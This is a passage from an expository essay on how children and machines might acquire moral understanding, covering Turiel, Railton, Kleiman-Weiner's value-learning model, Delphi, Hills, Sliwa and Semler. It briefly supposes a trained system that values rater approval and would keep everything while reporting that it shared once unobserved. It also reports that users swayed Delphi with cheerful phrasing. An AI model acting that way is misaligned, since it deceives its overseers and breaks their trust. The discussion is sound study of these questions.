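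This is fairly strong evidence that early helping does not depend on rewards or praise, but much weaker evidence that toddlers respond to moral reasons. A toddler who returns a marker may just want the man to finish what he is doing, and she might hand it over as readily if he were about to scribble on another child's picture. Three young human-raised chimpanzees also fetched out-of-reach objects for a keeper, though they did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem.

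### Rules that a teacher cannot change

The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a better test for reasons. An interviewer tells a child about someone who breaks a rule, then asks whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, if no rule forbade it, or if it happened in another country. Children typically say that hitting would still be wrong, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Earlier psychologists, including Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, had thought young children confuse morality with convention. According to Ball (2017), children can apply these criteria from about age three.

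In *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments*, Smetana, Rote and colleagues interviewed 70 American children, aged two and a half to four and from middle-income families, three times over a year. At the first interview the children already distinguished moral from conventional offences on every criterion except deserved punishment, on which only the older children distinguished them. Over the year the children came to see more clearly that moral offences are wrong whatever an authority says.

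These children were judging imaginary cases, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that a teacher would be wrong to allow hitting than to defy the teacher. But Railton cites research in several cultures in which three- and four-year-olds question and resist an authority's rule when they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. He also cites experiments in which preschoolers shared their gains with a partner to make up for an undeserved punishment, and three-year-olds tried to stop one person from wronging another.

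The children object to what the adult in charge wants, so learning what that adult approves of cannot explain this very well. They might have learned from other adults which rules to treat as fixed, but Railton doubts that this is the main explanation, because parents in many societies give their children little direct instruction.

Research across cultures has seriously challenged Turiel's test. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues reported that people in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar considered it a grave wrong for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. They saw many of the rules that Americans would call customs as being as binding as rules against harm. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the disagreement was about facts, because people who believe that the haircut endangers the father's soul are condemning what they understand to be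 a harm.

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tried to rule out that reply in 1993. They interviewed people in Brazil and Philadelphia about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Well-off Americans mostly said that nobody should interfere. Many poorer participants, especially in Brazil, said that someone should stop or punish the family, even when they could not name a victim. Defenders of Turiel suspect that some participants did not believe the act was harmless. Daniel Kelly and colleagues raised the opposite problem in 2007. They found that people were more willing to accept the whipping of a sailor on a ship three hundred years ago than on a ship today, so people do not always treat harm as wrong regardless of time and custom.

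The challenge weakens the claim that everyone treats harm and fairness as moral matters and custom as a separate kind of rule. It does much less to weaken the finding that children believe there are some rules a teacher can't change. It also limits what passing the test can show. A child who insists that the haircut is wrong whatever anyone says treats the rule as a moral one, but she may still be mistaken about whether there is any moral reason against the haircut.

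### Railton on trust and other minds

Railton thinks that children become sensitive to ethics mainly through the abilities they use to learn everything else. He begins with language, arguing that babies overhear a great deal of speech, form expectations about what comes next, and correct them. Because speech has structure, representing that structure improves their predictions. This is his reply to some theorists who held that children hear too little speech to learn grammar without an innate module for it.

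A baby also has to predict people. Railton cites the "good regulator theorem" from control theory, which holds that an ideally efficient controller of a system needs a model of that system. Nothing in a baby's surroundings matters more to her than the people who feed her, so she needs a model of them. She may start by assuming that other minds are like hers, but then she will often be wrong about people who want or know different things. She therefore comes to represent their wants and beliefs as theirs, and to track how people treat each other as well as how they treat her. Railton calls this non-egocentric modelling and compares it to a foraging animal's map of its territory, which does not depend on where the animal is standing.

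Someone who can't tell how an act affects other people, or whether it was an accident, will judge it badly, so moral judgement needs an understanding of other minds. Railton reports that children who understand other minds better get on better with their peers, even after researchers allow for other abilities. But moral judgement and the understanding of other minds may not develop at quite the same pace. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012) call the well-replicated findings on young children's moral judgements surprising, given what psychologists know about preschoolers' understanding of others.

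A baby has to rely on her eyes first and make corrections later, because she cannot check whether they are reliable without using them. She has to rely on people in the same way, because if she waited until they had proved themselves, she would never get the evidence. Railton calls this default trust, and he pairs it with a readiness to cooperate before others have earned it. He says that two-year-olds working alone solve problems about as well as chimpanzees of the same age. But two-year-olds also spontaneously work together on a task and share the proceeds, and Railton thinks this difference explains much of what humans have achieved.

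Railton finds signs of social modelling in adult judgement too. He asks students in his lectures at the University of Michigan about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. In one case, you can save the five by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Between 60% and 70% say that you should not. In another case, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a bystander will see the gesture, step onto the track and be killed. Between 70% and 90% say that you should wave. In both cases, one person dies at a distance because of a gesture. But most students would trust a roommate less for beckoning, while most would not trust a roommate less for waving. Railton's hypothesis is that they judge the act partly by asking what kind of person would do it. He admits that his classroom polls are only suggestive. The students could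 just as well trust the beckoner less because they have already decided that beckoning is wrong.

Railton concludes that machines could acquire ethical sensitivity in a similar way, by working alongside people and predicting them, without needing human-like feelings. They could infer what people want from how they behave, give those wants weight in their decisions, and keep agreements. Governments and companies already make commitments and hold themselves to norms without having feelings. The people who run companies do have feelings, though, which weakens the comparison. A further question is whether a machine without feelings could understand why an act is wrong.

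People with psychopathic traits pose a problem for this account. A swindler with such traits might notice that a widow is lonely, predict which compliments will win her over, and know how frightened she will be when her savings are gone. He would have an excellent non-egocentric model of her but not care what happens to her.

Railton replies by citing research that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foresight about their own lives, so they are not the masterminds of popular imagination. He grants that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but says they succeed by exploiting trust that others maintain, and that no known human community consists mainly of such people. A community that wants to gain knowledge together does better if its members cooperate. For instance, a fleet of self-driving cars will learn to drive safely much faster if the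 cars share their data than if each uses its own to gain an advantage.

This is a good argument against a society of swindlers, but not against a single swindler living among trusting people. An AI system that people had let into their homes and offices would be in the same position as that swindler. The deficits may also be specific to human brains. In any case, Railton himself describes an ethical machine as one that would "accord intrinsic weight to others' imputed goals". The swindler gives the widow's goals no such weight, and learning to predict her better would not make him do so.

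### A model of learning whom to care about

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, represent this weight as a number, and try to explain how children learn it from the behaviour of a few people. In their model, a person's utility combines her own welfare with everyone else's:

U = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ αj × welfare of person j

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how much she cares about others in general, and αj is how much she cares about person j in particular. If γ is 0, she is completely selfish.

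Children see what people do and must infer the weights from that. Suppose a father can either take 3 units of welfare for himself and leave 3 for his child, or take 5 and leave none. For simplicity, let his utility be his own welfare plus a times the child's, where a is either 1 (he cares about the child as much as himself) or 0 (he does not care about the child at all). This ranks the options in the same order as the full formula does when γ is one half. The learner starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to each value of a.

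| | Utility if a = 1 | Utility if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share (3, 3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 |
| Keep (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The father shares. To work out how likely that choice was, the model uses a logistic rule like the one for pairwise ratings:

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(keep) − U(share)))

A caring father would share with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. An uncaring one would share with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or about 0.12. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he cares is now

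0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.86

If he makes the same choice again, it rises to about 0.97. The calculation leaves out the possibility that he is sharing to impress his wife. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simplify in a similar way by assuming that people do not plan for the later consequences of their actions.

The model derives each αj from weights on a few general relationships, because a child who learned a separate weight for every person would not know how to treat a stranger. People may give weight to their relatives, to members of their own group, to those who have returned their favours, to a wider circle of cooperators, and to everyone. Each person can also have particular attachments. If the learner infers that the father favours relatives, it can predict how he will treat a cousin it has never seen. The learner also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar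 weights, so it can learn about the rest by watching some of them.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner mostly observed its relatives and its own group. It quickly inferred how they weighed other people's interests, but its estimates for the other group remained very uncertain. The simulations show that such learning is possible, but no children took part, so they don't show whether children learn this way. The model also omits much of ordinary morality, including what people deserve and rules that forbid an act whatever its consequences.

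### From inferring to adopting

A probability of 0.86 is a belief about the father. The learner could hold it, predict him well, and still take all five units when its own turn comes, as the swindler would. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat how the learner sets its own weights as a separate problem, and they first speak of "moral learning itself" when they reach it.

One of their answers is that learners move towards the values of people they already value. In the father's case, let w be the weight that his daughter gives to her little brother's welfare and v the value she places on her father. Suppose she has concluded that his weight on the boy is 1. She then chooses w to maximise

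−v × (w − 1)²

If v is 1, raising w from 0 to 1 raises the result from −1 to 0, so she comes to care about her brother. If v is 0, the result is 0 for every w, and she has no reason to change w. Prediction alone therefore cannot produce concern for others in this model. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that a child starts with a primitive attachment to a caregiver and that concern spreads from there. If her father cares about their neighbours, she begins to value them too, and then their values influence hers.

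Suppose she also has an uncle who gives her brother no weight, and she values the uncle half as much as her father. The best compromise is then w = 2/3. The two men influence her according to how much she values them, not how good their reasons are, so whether she becomes better at responding to moral reasons depends heavily on whom she happens to love. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that a demagogue can narrow people's concern in the same way that an admired figure such as Martin Luther King can widen it.

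Their other answer is that people adjust their principles to fit their attachments. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn grows up with principles that give almost no weight to Black people, then befriends Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He comes to care about Jim much more than his principles allow. He can close the gap by giving more weight to everyone, including people he has never met.

This process can produce a moral view that nobody in the society holds yet, which averaging cannot do. In one set of simulations, a quarter of the people in each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, and after three generations people gave most weight to impartial principles. When people mostly became attached to those they met often, the shift took about ten generations. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues switched off the pressure for consistency, people's values barely changed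 from one generation to the next. This part of the model comes closest to explaining how someone from a slave-owning society could turn against slavery.

The same pressure can also narrow a person's concern. Someone who comes to hate one member of a group may give the whole group less weight. Even a loving attachment may not lead to a good result. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a father with homophobic views who learns that his child is gay. He could remove the inconsistency by revising his principles, but also by making an exception for his child or loving the child less. Reasoning with others may help people choose well among such options. *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change* attributes changes in moral judgement between childhood and adulthood to reasoning about disagreements and dilemmas.

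### Which machines adopt what they infer

A program that only performs inverse reinforcement learning can infer how much the father cares about his child, but it has no weights of its own to change.

The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative game does adopt values, but in an unusual way, because it shares the payoff of whoever it serves. It will help the father share with his child if he cares about the child and help him keep everything if he doesn't, because the child matters to the robot only as far as the child matters to him. In the terms of the model, the designers have given the robot a fixed attachment to one man and no other attachments that could compete with it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say their own proposal for machines fits well with this game, but they would start the machine with a broad set of moral principles and have it learn the weights partly from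 the people it meets.

Language models are harder to classify. A reward model learns to predict raters' choices, which is only inference about the raters. Developers then use it to train a policy, the system that produces the answers, and it is not obvious whether this training amounts to adopting the raters' values.

In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, the weight a child gives to another person's welfare is defined by its effect on the child's choices. It would be odd to hold a machine to a stricter standard. If training leads a system to share in a wide range of new situations, including ones unlike any in its training, there is a good case that it now gives weight to the other person's welfare.

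The objection is that training may have taught the system to value something else. Suppose that raters reward a system for sharing with a child, and that they can always see what the child receives. A system that gave weight to the child and one that gave weight to the raters' approval would earn the same rewards. They would behave differently only when the raters could not see, for instance if they could keep everything and report that they had shared. The first system is like the girl who cares about her brother, and the second is like the girl who behaves only until she gets to her aunt's house. Researchers who train machines to learn altruism from different cultural groups face the same uncertainty about what the machines have learned.

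So training a policy on an inferred reward does make a system adopt something, but we can tell what it has adopted only from cases where the action raters would approve of isn't the one that is best for the child. Even if the system has adopted a concern for the child, it would have adopted indifference just as readily if the raters had rewarded that. Children depend on their teachers too, but a child who loves her brother has a reason of her own to doubt a parent who tells her that he doesn't matter.

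### Learning from verdicts

Designers can also train a machine on what people say about acts. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses people's moral judgements to build a model for self-driving vehicles. It draws on the account of how children learn moral theories from sparse data.

Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, had no explicit weights. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. A user typed in a description and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". It returned a negative verdict on killing a bear and on killing a bear to please your child, but a positive one on killing a bear to save your child. In the original evaluation, human judges accepted about 92% of its answers,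 compared with 52% for GPT-3, a general language model that had received no examples of the task. Those scores are historical and don't show what current systems can do.

Delphi's verdicts about the bear suggest that it had picked up something about reasons, since it matters morally whether the killing saves a life or only amuses someone. But users soon found that they could get approval for terrible acts by adding a cheerful phrase, such as "if it makes everybody happy". Delphi should not have been so easy to sway if it was judging acts by the harm they do, but it would make this mistake if it had learned which phrases usually accompany approval. It may well have relied partly on harm and partly on phrasing.

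Delphi made no choices on anyone's behalf, so it could not show concern for anyone through its actions. It had learned to predict what people would say about an act, as an anthropologist might, and Jiang and colleagues presented it as a model of people's judgements rather than a source of moral advice. But an anthropologist can also think the people she studies are wrong, and Delphi's training gave it no separate way to form such a view.

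The four-year-old who tells her teacher that hitting would be wrong even if he allowed it is resisting only one person. If everyone around her approved of hitting, she might approve of it too. Similarly, if a single careless rater had called hitting fine, thousands of other verdicts would have outweighed his in Delphi's training. If Jiang and colleagues had reversed every label about hitting, Delphi would presumably have classified it as acceptable. But Delphi lacked any pressure to revise the verdicts on which most of its raters agreed, such as the pressure Huck feels when his friendship with Jim conflicts with everything he has been taught.

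## What moral understanding requires

Delphi approved of terrible acts when a cheerful phrase was added to their descriptions. Someone who understood why those acts were wrong would have seen that the phrase did not make them less harmful to the victims. Moral understanding is a grasp of why acts are right or wrong that carries over to new cases. Philosophers disagree about what this grasp consists of, and a machine could satisfy some of their accounts while failing others. They agree more that giving good answers to moral questions is not enough. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, such answers do not show that a system has the understanding that would normally produce them.

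### Six abilities

In *Moral Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Alison Hills gives one of the most precise accounts of moral understanding. Let p be a moral claim and q the reason why it is true. On her account, someone who understands why p is true judges that p is true, judges that q is the reason, and has six abilities that she can use in suitable circumstances.

Suppose Nina is alone in a friend's flat and sees the friend's diary on the desk. Here p is that it would be wrong to read it, and q is that her friend wrote it for herself and has not chosen to share it. Now change the case. The friend has disappeared after talking about suicide, and her last entry may say where she went. In this case p′ is that Nina may read that entry, and q′ is that doing so may save her friend's life, which matters far more than the privacy of a page. If Nina understands, she can do the following:

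1. Follow someone else's explanation of p. When the friend's sister says that the diary contains thoughts meant for nobody else, Nina sees why that makes reading it wrong.
2. Explain p in her own words. She might say that her friend should decide who knows these things about her.
3. Get from q to p. If she learns only that a notebook holds thoughts its owner has kept private, she concludes that she probably shouldn't read it.
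4. Get from q′ to p′. When she learns that her friend is in danger and the last entry may help, she concludes that she may read it.
5. Get from p to q. If someone tells her only that reading the diary is wrong, she gives her friend's privacy as the reason, rather than the risk of getting caught.
6. Get from p′ to q′. If someone tells her that today she may read it, she can work out that this is because of the danger, and not because diaries stop being private when their owners go out.

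The changed case helps distinguish moral understanding from memorised rules. Someone who had memorised "diaries are private" could manage the ordinary case and then leave the diary shut while her friend was dying. If she had instead memorised "emergencies override privacy", she would open it, but might go on to read about the friend's love affairs. If Nina understands why the danger matters, she will stop once she has found the address.

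Hills also treats understanding as factive, so nobody can understand why something is so unless it is so. Writers who defended slavery in 1750 could follow, give and extend explanations fluently, but on her account they did not understand why slavery was permissible, because it wasn't. Anyone who uses the six abilities to test a machine therefore needs a view about which answers are right.

On this account, understanding also differs from ordinary knowledge. Nina's mother could tell her that reading diaries is wrong, and even why, without giving her the ability to work out what to do about a phone someone has left unlocked. Hills compares understanding to know-how, such as knowing how to ride a bike, which people mostly acquire through practice. A language model's training text contains a vast number of moral explanations, so the model's ability to produce another one is weak evidence of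 understanding. Success on changed cases unlike any in that text would be much better evidence.

### Knowing without explaining

Nina's grandmother would shut the diary. If asked why, she would only say "you just don't". But if she heard that the friend was missing, she would read the last page and close it again. She gets both cases right, though she would explain both badly.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, which the grandmother clearly has. On this view, Hills confuses understanding something with being able to put it into words. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* attributes to Sliwa the stronger claim that a gut feeling of wrongness can itself be an instance of moral understanding. Sliwa also objects that the six abilities leave out the importance of first-hand experience.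 A woman whose brother once read her diary aloud at dinner may understand what is wrong with doing that better than someone who has only heard the argument.

Hills could reply that the grandmother has most of the abilities in an unspoken form, since she drew the right conclusion in both cases. That is plausible, but it makes explaining in one's own words less essential than the list suggests. Other philosophers have also tried to tie understanding less closely to explanation. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, argues that understanding why an act is wrong just is knowing why it is wrong, and that "grasping" the reason is a way of knowing it rather than something extra. According to Dishaw, in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, what a person understands may be how a consideration supports an act, rather than why some explicitly moral claim is true. This fits the grandmother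 well, because she sees that the friend's privacy counts against opening the diary but may never think "reading it is wrong because..."

Language models have the opposite profile. They explain fluently, but their verdicts may be unreliable and their explanations may have nothing to do with those verdicts. So Sliwa's account is no easier for a machine to satisfy, even though it requires less. Knowledge has to be more than a lucky guess, and it is hard to count a correct verdict as knowledge if a cheerful phrase would have made Delphi reverse it. It is also unclear how far Sliwa would extend her account. She treats moral reasoning as one of several routes to moral knowledge, but she may not have been considering something that could not reason at all.

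### Sensitivity without a rulebook

Suppose the friend had left the diary open on Nina's pillow, or the diary belonged to Nina's nine-year-old son, or to a dead poet whose biography she was writing. Each change affects what she should do, and nobody could list all such changes in advance. Some philosophers conclude that moral understanding is a trained sensitivity to what matters, which no set of rules can capture. Groff and Symons (2023) find a view of this kind in Aristotle. They argue that his notion of full moral virtue is hard to reduce to an algorithm, and they think it may show the limits of "artificial wisdom".

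In 2024 the philosopher J. Graff argued that machines cannot, even in principle, have the sensitivity that moral understanding requires. The argument, which Semler summarises in the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a shared form of life, roughly the background of activities, needs and reactions that people have in common. A machine does not share this background, so in a new situation it may overlook the features that matter or weigh them in unexpected ways.

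But a language model does not work from a rulebook either. Oluwaseun Sanwoolu, a doctoral candidate in philosophy, argues that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are built to be sensitive to context and so play a role similar to practical judgement. She still denies that such systems are moral agents, according to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* (2025). Nobody can read moral rules off a network's billions of numerical settings, and if those settings count as a code, the connections in a brain might too.

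This objection doesn't refute Graff's point about a shared life, which is about whether a machine's sense of what is relevant will match ours in situations unlike its training. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* connects moral sensitivity with hormones, felt emotion and interoception, the sense of one's own bodily state, and considers whether engineers could imitate these processes. Someone who flushes at the thought of a stranger reading her diary has a signal that a machine would have to get from somewhere else. But Graff predicts only that machines may go wrong in new situations, and does not show that they must. Semler roughly agrees, since she thinks existing systems lack the sensitivity a moral agent needs but sees no barrier in principle.

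### Acting for the right reasons

Immanuel Kant imagined two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one out of duty and the other because cheating would be bad for business. Hills uses the example to distinguish right action from morally worthy action, which is right action for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) apply a similar standard to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They argue that AI systems cannot act for the right reasons, and that morality sometimes requires the right intentions. In their view, a weapon that fired only at legitimate targets would still be objectionable, because it could not hold its fire out of regard for a civilian.

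This may be a good objection to such weapons, but it concerns action rather than understanding. The self-interested shopkeeper may understand why cheating is wrong. Nina might leave the diary shut only because her friend's brother is in the next room, though she could explain exactly what would be wrong with reading it. The philosopher Julia Markovits thinks people can sometimes act in a morally worthy way on someone else's word, much as a patient has good reason to take a medicine because her doctor recommends it. If so, a person could also act for the right reasons without understanding why the act is right. Hills answers that the adviser's action and the follower's differ, because only the adviser is responding to what makes the act right.

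A defender of the condition can reply that understanding has to show in conduct somewhere. We credit the shopkeeper with understanding because elsewhere in his life he resents people who cheat him and scolds his son for stealing. If a system never acted for moral reasons, we would have little basis for saying it grasped such reasons rather than just having information about what people call wrong. So acting for the right reasons is probably best treated as evidence of understanding, and as part of moral competence, which means producing acceptable outputs because of the morally relevant considerations.

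Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes the claim that no machine could act for moral reasons. She argues that if an agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps, it has acted for a moral reason, and that none of this requires feeling.

### Consciousness and feeling

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no phenomenal consciousness, meaning that it feels nothing, not even pain. In 2021 the philosopher Carissa Véliz called algorithms "moral zombies". She argued that because they are not sentient, they lack autonomy and cannot respond to moral reasons. In her view, a moral agent must "feel the pull" of reasons rather than merely register them.

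Raffaele Rodogno makes a related argument about concepts. A blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches could make most of the inferences about red that sighted people make, but Rodogno thinks she would miss the connections between colours and moods, which depend on how colours look. Similarly, someone who had never felt guilt or indignation would not fully grasp "morally wrong". In Nina's case, an assistant that had never felt exposed might know that people hate others reading their diaries without grasping what is so bad about it.

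Semler disagrees with both arguments. She says the blind woman still has the concept of red and can learn that blue calms people and why. Pain is the more important case. People apply the concept of pain to others without feeling anything themselves. A being that knew everything about pain except how it feels would know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what they do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know what it owes others. Feelings often help people notice moral reasons, but fear and frustration also mislead them, and people sometimes decide well without feeling pulled in any direction. She adds that none of Hills's six abilities requires consciousness.

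Psychopaths are the usual counterexample. Elisa Aaltola argues that they can work out what other people feel but do not share it, which is why they are not moral agents. Semler replies that they may understand morality but lack the motivation to act on it, which would make them moral agents, but bad ones. Or they may not be moral agents, but for some reason other than a lack of shared feeling.

Her arguments work well if understanding consists of what an agent can infer, notice and do. She observes that a zombie would use moral concepts just as people do. A critic who thinks that feeling is part of understanding will say that the zombie uses the words correctly without understanding them, and her argument gives that critic little reason to reconsider. But the critic still needs to explain what the zombie cannot do morally because it lacks feeling.

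The weaker claim that feeling is a source of evidence is easier to defend. The woman whose brother read her diary aloud knows about a harm that others might overlook. A machine without feelings would have to learn about that harm in some other way, perhaps from thousands of people's descriptions, and might miss what nobody had managed to describe. Semler accepts that agents without consciousness may need to compensate by being more sensitive in other ways, and Railton also holds that ethical sensitivity does not need human-like feelings.

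Even so, such an agent would not substitute for a person in every role. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that artificial moral agents without consciousness would differ from humans in moral status and emotional life, and that both differences matter for relationships and responsibility. For example, Nina's friend might reasonably want an apology from someone who could feel sorry.

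### Understanding without being moved

An amoralist is someone who has an excellent theoretical understanding of morality but doesn't care about it. An example would be a professor who writes fine papers on cruelty, gives her students sound advice about it, and torments her husband without any reluctance. Some philosophers doubt that such a person really judges cruelty to be wrong. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the place "where thought becomes practical". Internalists hold that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate, and externalists deny it. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 41% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism.

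Dung discusses an argument that internalism is good news for AI safety. If there are knowable moral truths, an AI system far more intelligent than people would know them, and if moral judgements motivate, it would act on them. Dung replies that this misunderstands internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement rather than a prediction about what intelligence will cause. If a system output "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist could accept that this had happened and say that the system had not made a sincere moral judgement, but the system would be no less dangerous.

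Railton suggests that learning to respond to ethical features may be closely connected to general intelligence. Dung similarly replies that a system could become the best in the world at working out what it morally ought to do and still have no motive to do it. But Dung leaves open whether engineers could train the full range of human problem-solving abilities with just any goal, since some goals might not produce such complex abilities.

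The dispute affects Hills's account too, because her list starts with judging that an act is wrong. A strict internalist could say that the professor fails at that first step and so does not understand, however well she explains. That conclusion seems wrong. People would say that the professor knows what is wrong with cruelty, and they would blame her more because she knows. Similarly, a kind woman who becomes so depressed that she stops caring about anything hasn't forgotten why cruelty is wrong.

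Many internalists avoid such cases by saying only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. That accounts for the depressed woman, but it is hard to apply to a machine, since nobody has said what a psychologically normal machine would be. Motivation therefore seems to be separate from moral understanding, though the case of the swindler and his widow shows why we should want a machine to have both.

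### Answering for what one says

If Nina tells the friend's sister that she was right to read the last entry, the sister can ask why. If Nina's reason turns out to be false, Nina may have to take back the claim and apologise, and the sister may trust her less. An assistant that produces the same sentence can answer the sister's question with another sentence, but it has risked nothing.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, builds a theory on this difference. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, he treats meaning as participation in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Participants take on commitments, and others can challenge them, demand justification and impose sanctions. Language models produce sentences that enter this practice, but people do all the assessing and bear all the responsibility. His criterion is "not behavioral but positional", so no performance on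 any test could meet it, and more capable models would come no closer. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

For Fenoglio, whether a model understands is a secondary question. His view implies a condition on moral understanding only if one also assumes that nobody can grasp a moral reason without being answerable for it.

One objection is that engineers could build machines that take part in moral practices such as blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots able to tell combatants from civilians should also be able to interpret blame and respond to it properly, since they will sometimes make mistakes. Fenoglio could reply that adjusting to blame is still only behaviour, and that a commander would be responsible for any deaths the robot caused.

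Slavery provides a stronger objection to the further premise. Slave societies often barred enslaved people from testifying against free people or holding them to account, yet the enslaved understood what was wrong with slavery better than the judges did. Enslaved people did have standing in a practice of their own, as a defender of the premise can point out, because they gave and demanded reasons among themselves. But it would be strange if their understanding depended on that standing. A woman enslaved alone on a remote farm, with nobody to listen to her reasons, could still have fully understood what was wrong with slavery. Accountability bears more on whether we should accept a machine's word than on whether the machine understands why an act is wrong.

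### Semler's case against the systems of 2024

Semler's thesis concludes that artificial systems could in principle be moral agents, but that the ones she examined were not. She argues that they lacked the beliefs, desires and intentions that intentional action requires, then sets this aside to ask how well they would meet the moral requirements alone. One of those requirements is responsiveness to moral reasons, which she divides into noticing morally relevant features, recognising them as moral reasons, and changing one's conduct because of them.

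A robot vacuum cleaner that avoids bumping into people has almost no moral responsiveness, because it avoids table legs in the same way. MedEthEx, a 2006 program for medical ethics, could weigh autonomy, the avoidance of harm and the patient's good, but only after someone had entered them in the right form, and it could not have noticed that a patient was frightened. Chatbots do better because they often recognise harmful requests that nobody has labelled as harmful, so Semler credits them with a rudimentary form of responsiveness.

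Semler's main objection concerns recognition. A man who keeps a sexist joke to himself because the women in the room would stop talking to him has a reason for keeping quiet, but not a moral one. Semler argues that a chatbot trained on human ratings is always in his position. It declines to produce sexist text because raters ranked such text low, and it would produce that text if they had ranked it high. She considers Patrick Butlin's argument that some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons in a minimal sense, because they look several steps ahead and choose what brings the most reward in the long run. She replies that even if he is right, those reasons concern human preferences rather than morality. On changing one's conduct, she warns that a machine might recognise a moral reason and still fail to act on it, like an addict, because the goals it acquired in training were stronger.

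On moral understanding, she applies both Hills's account and Sliwa's and relies heavily on experiments:

- In 2023 Wang, Yue and Sun found that language models often gave up correct answers when users pushed back with invalid criticisms.
- Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that performance on multiplication fell from nearly perfect to zero as the numbers got longer, which suggested that the models were matching patterns rather than multiplying.
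- Yang and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model has to identify Stevie Wonder and then his mother, and it often failed to connect the two steps.
- Almeida and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers to moral and legal questions correlated with people's but differed from them in systematic ways.
- OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, planned better than earlier models in late 2024, but not reliably on longer problems.

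Sliwa cites poor scores on a test of moral knowledge by Hendrycks and colleagues. She discounts a more favourable result, in which GPT-4 matched graduate students on a standard test of moral reasoning, partly because the model's training text probably contained similar reasoning. She answers the objection that people also rationalise and make biased judgements by saying that people at least show strong evidence of having the capacities they sometimes fail to use.

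Several of her premises are conceptual, so they don't depend on any particular model. These include the claims that behaving in accordance with moral reasons differs from acting for them, that moral understanding requires either flexible reasoning or moral knowledge, and that neither requires consciousness. Her conclusion that language models lack moral understanding also depends on the experiments, and newer systems no longer show the general failures of reasoning she describes. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes current AI agents as capable of "open-ended and highly competent reasoning across a wide range of domains". Performance on long multiplication was always indirect evidence about moral understanding. If models now reason well, this part of her argument no longer shows that they lack moral understanding, though it doesn't follow that they have it.

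The argument about ratings is harder to classify because it combines a conceptual point with a claim about what training puts into a model. Semler infers that claim from the training method rather than from a measurement. Opposite ratings would have produced opposite behaviour, but that does not show what the model responds to now. If Nina's parents had praised her for snooping, she might have become a snoop, yet she may now leave diaries alone for her friends' sake. Semler replies that children develop the ability to reflect critically on moral principles, which systems trained on patterns and ratings do not seem able to acquire. That is a fair point about the systems of 2024, but it is again a claim about what machines can do, which later evidence could overturn.

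Looking inside models might help show whether they understand morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers could identify moral categories from a network's internal activity, mostly in its middle layers. This suggests that a model can represent harm as such, although it does not show that the model refuses a request because of the harm. The paper also calls these representations brittle and cites work in which models changed their moral justifications depending on who seemed to be asking. A mismatch between a model's justifications and its choices would also be evidence against understanding. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that some of the 13 models it studied gave sophisticated justifications for much less sophisticated choices.

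### A sense of justice without sentience

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar instead use political philosophy to argue that artificial moral agency is possible. John Rawls held that people count as full and equal members of society because they have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, and the other is the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes a life worthwhile. He described a sense of justice as the capacity to understand, apply and act from shared principles of justice, so it includes both understanding and motivation. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, and that a system without feelings could therefore be a person in Rawls's sense.

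They do not think any current system qualifies, and they doubt that a transformer alone ever will. They expect the moral powers to appear only if engineers design for them. Persistence is one difficulty. A copy of a model that runs for a few minutes could perhaps be sentient in that time, but Rawls ascribed the moral powers to people over a complete life.

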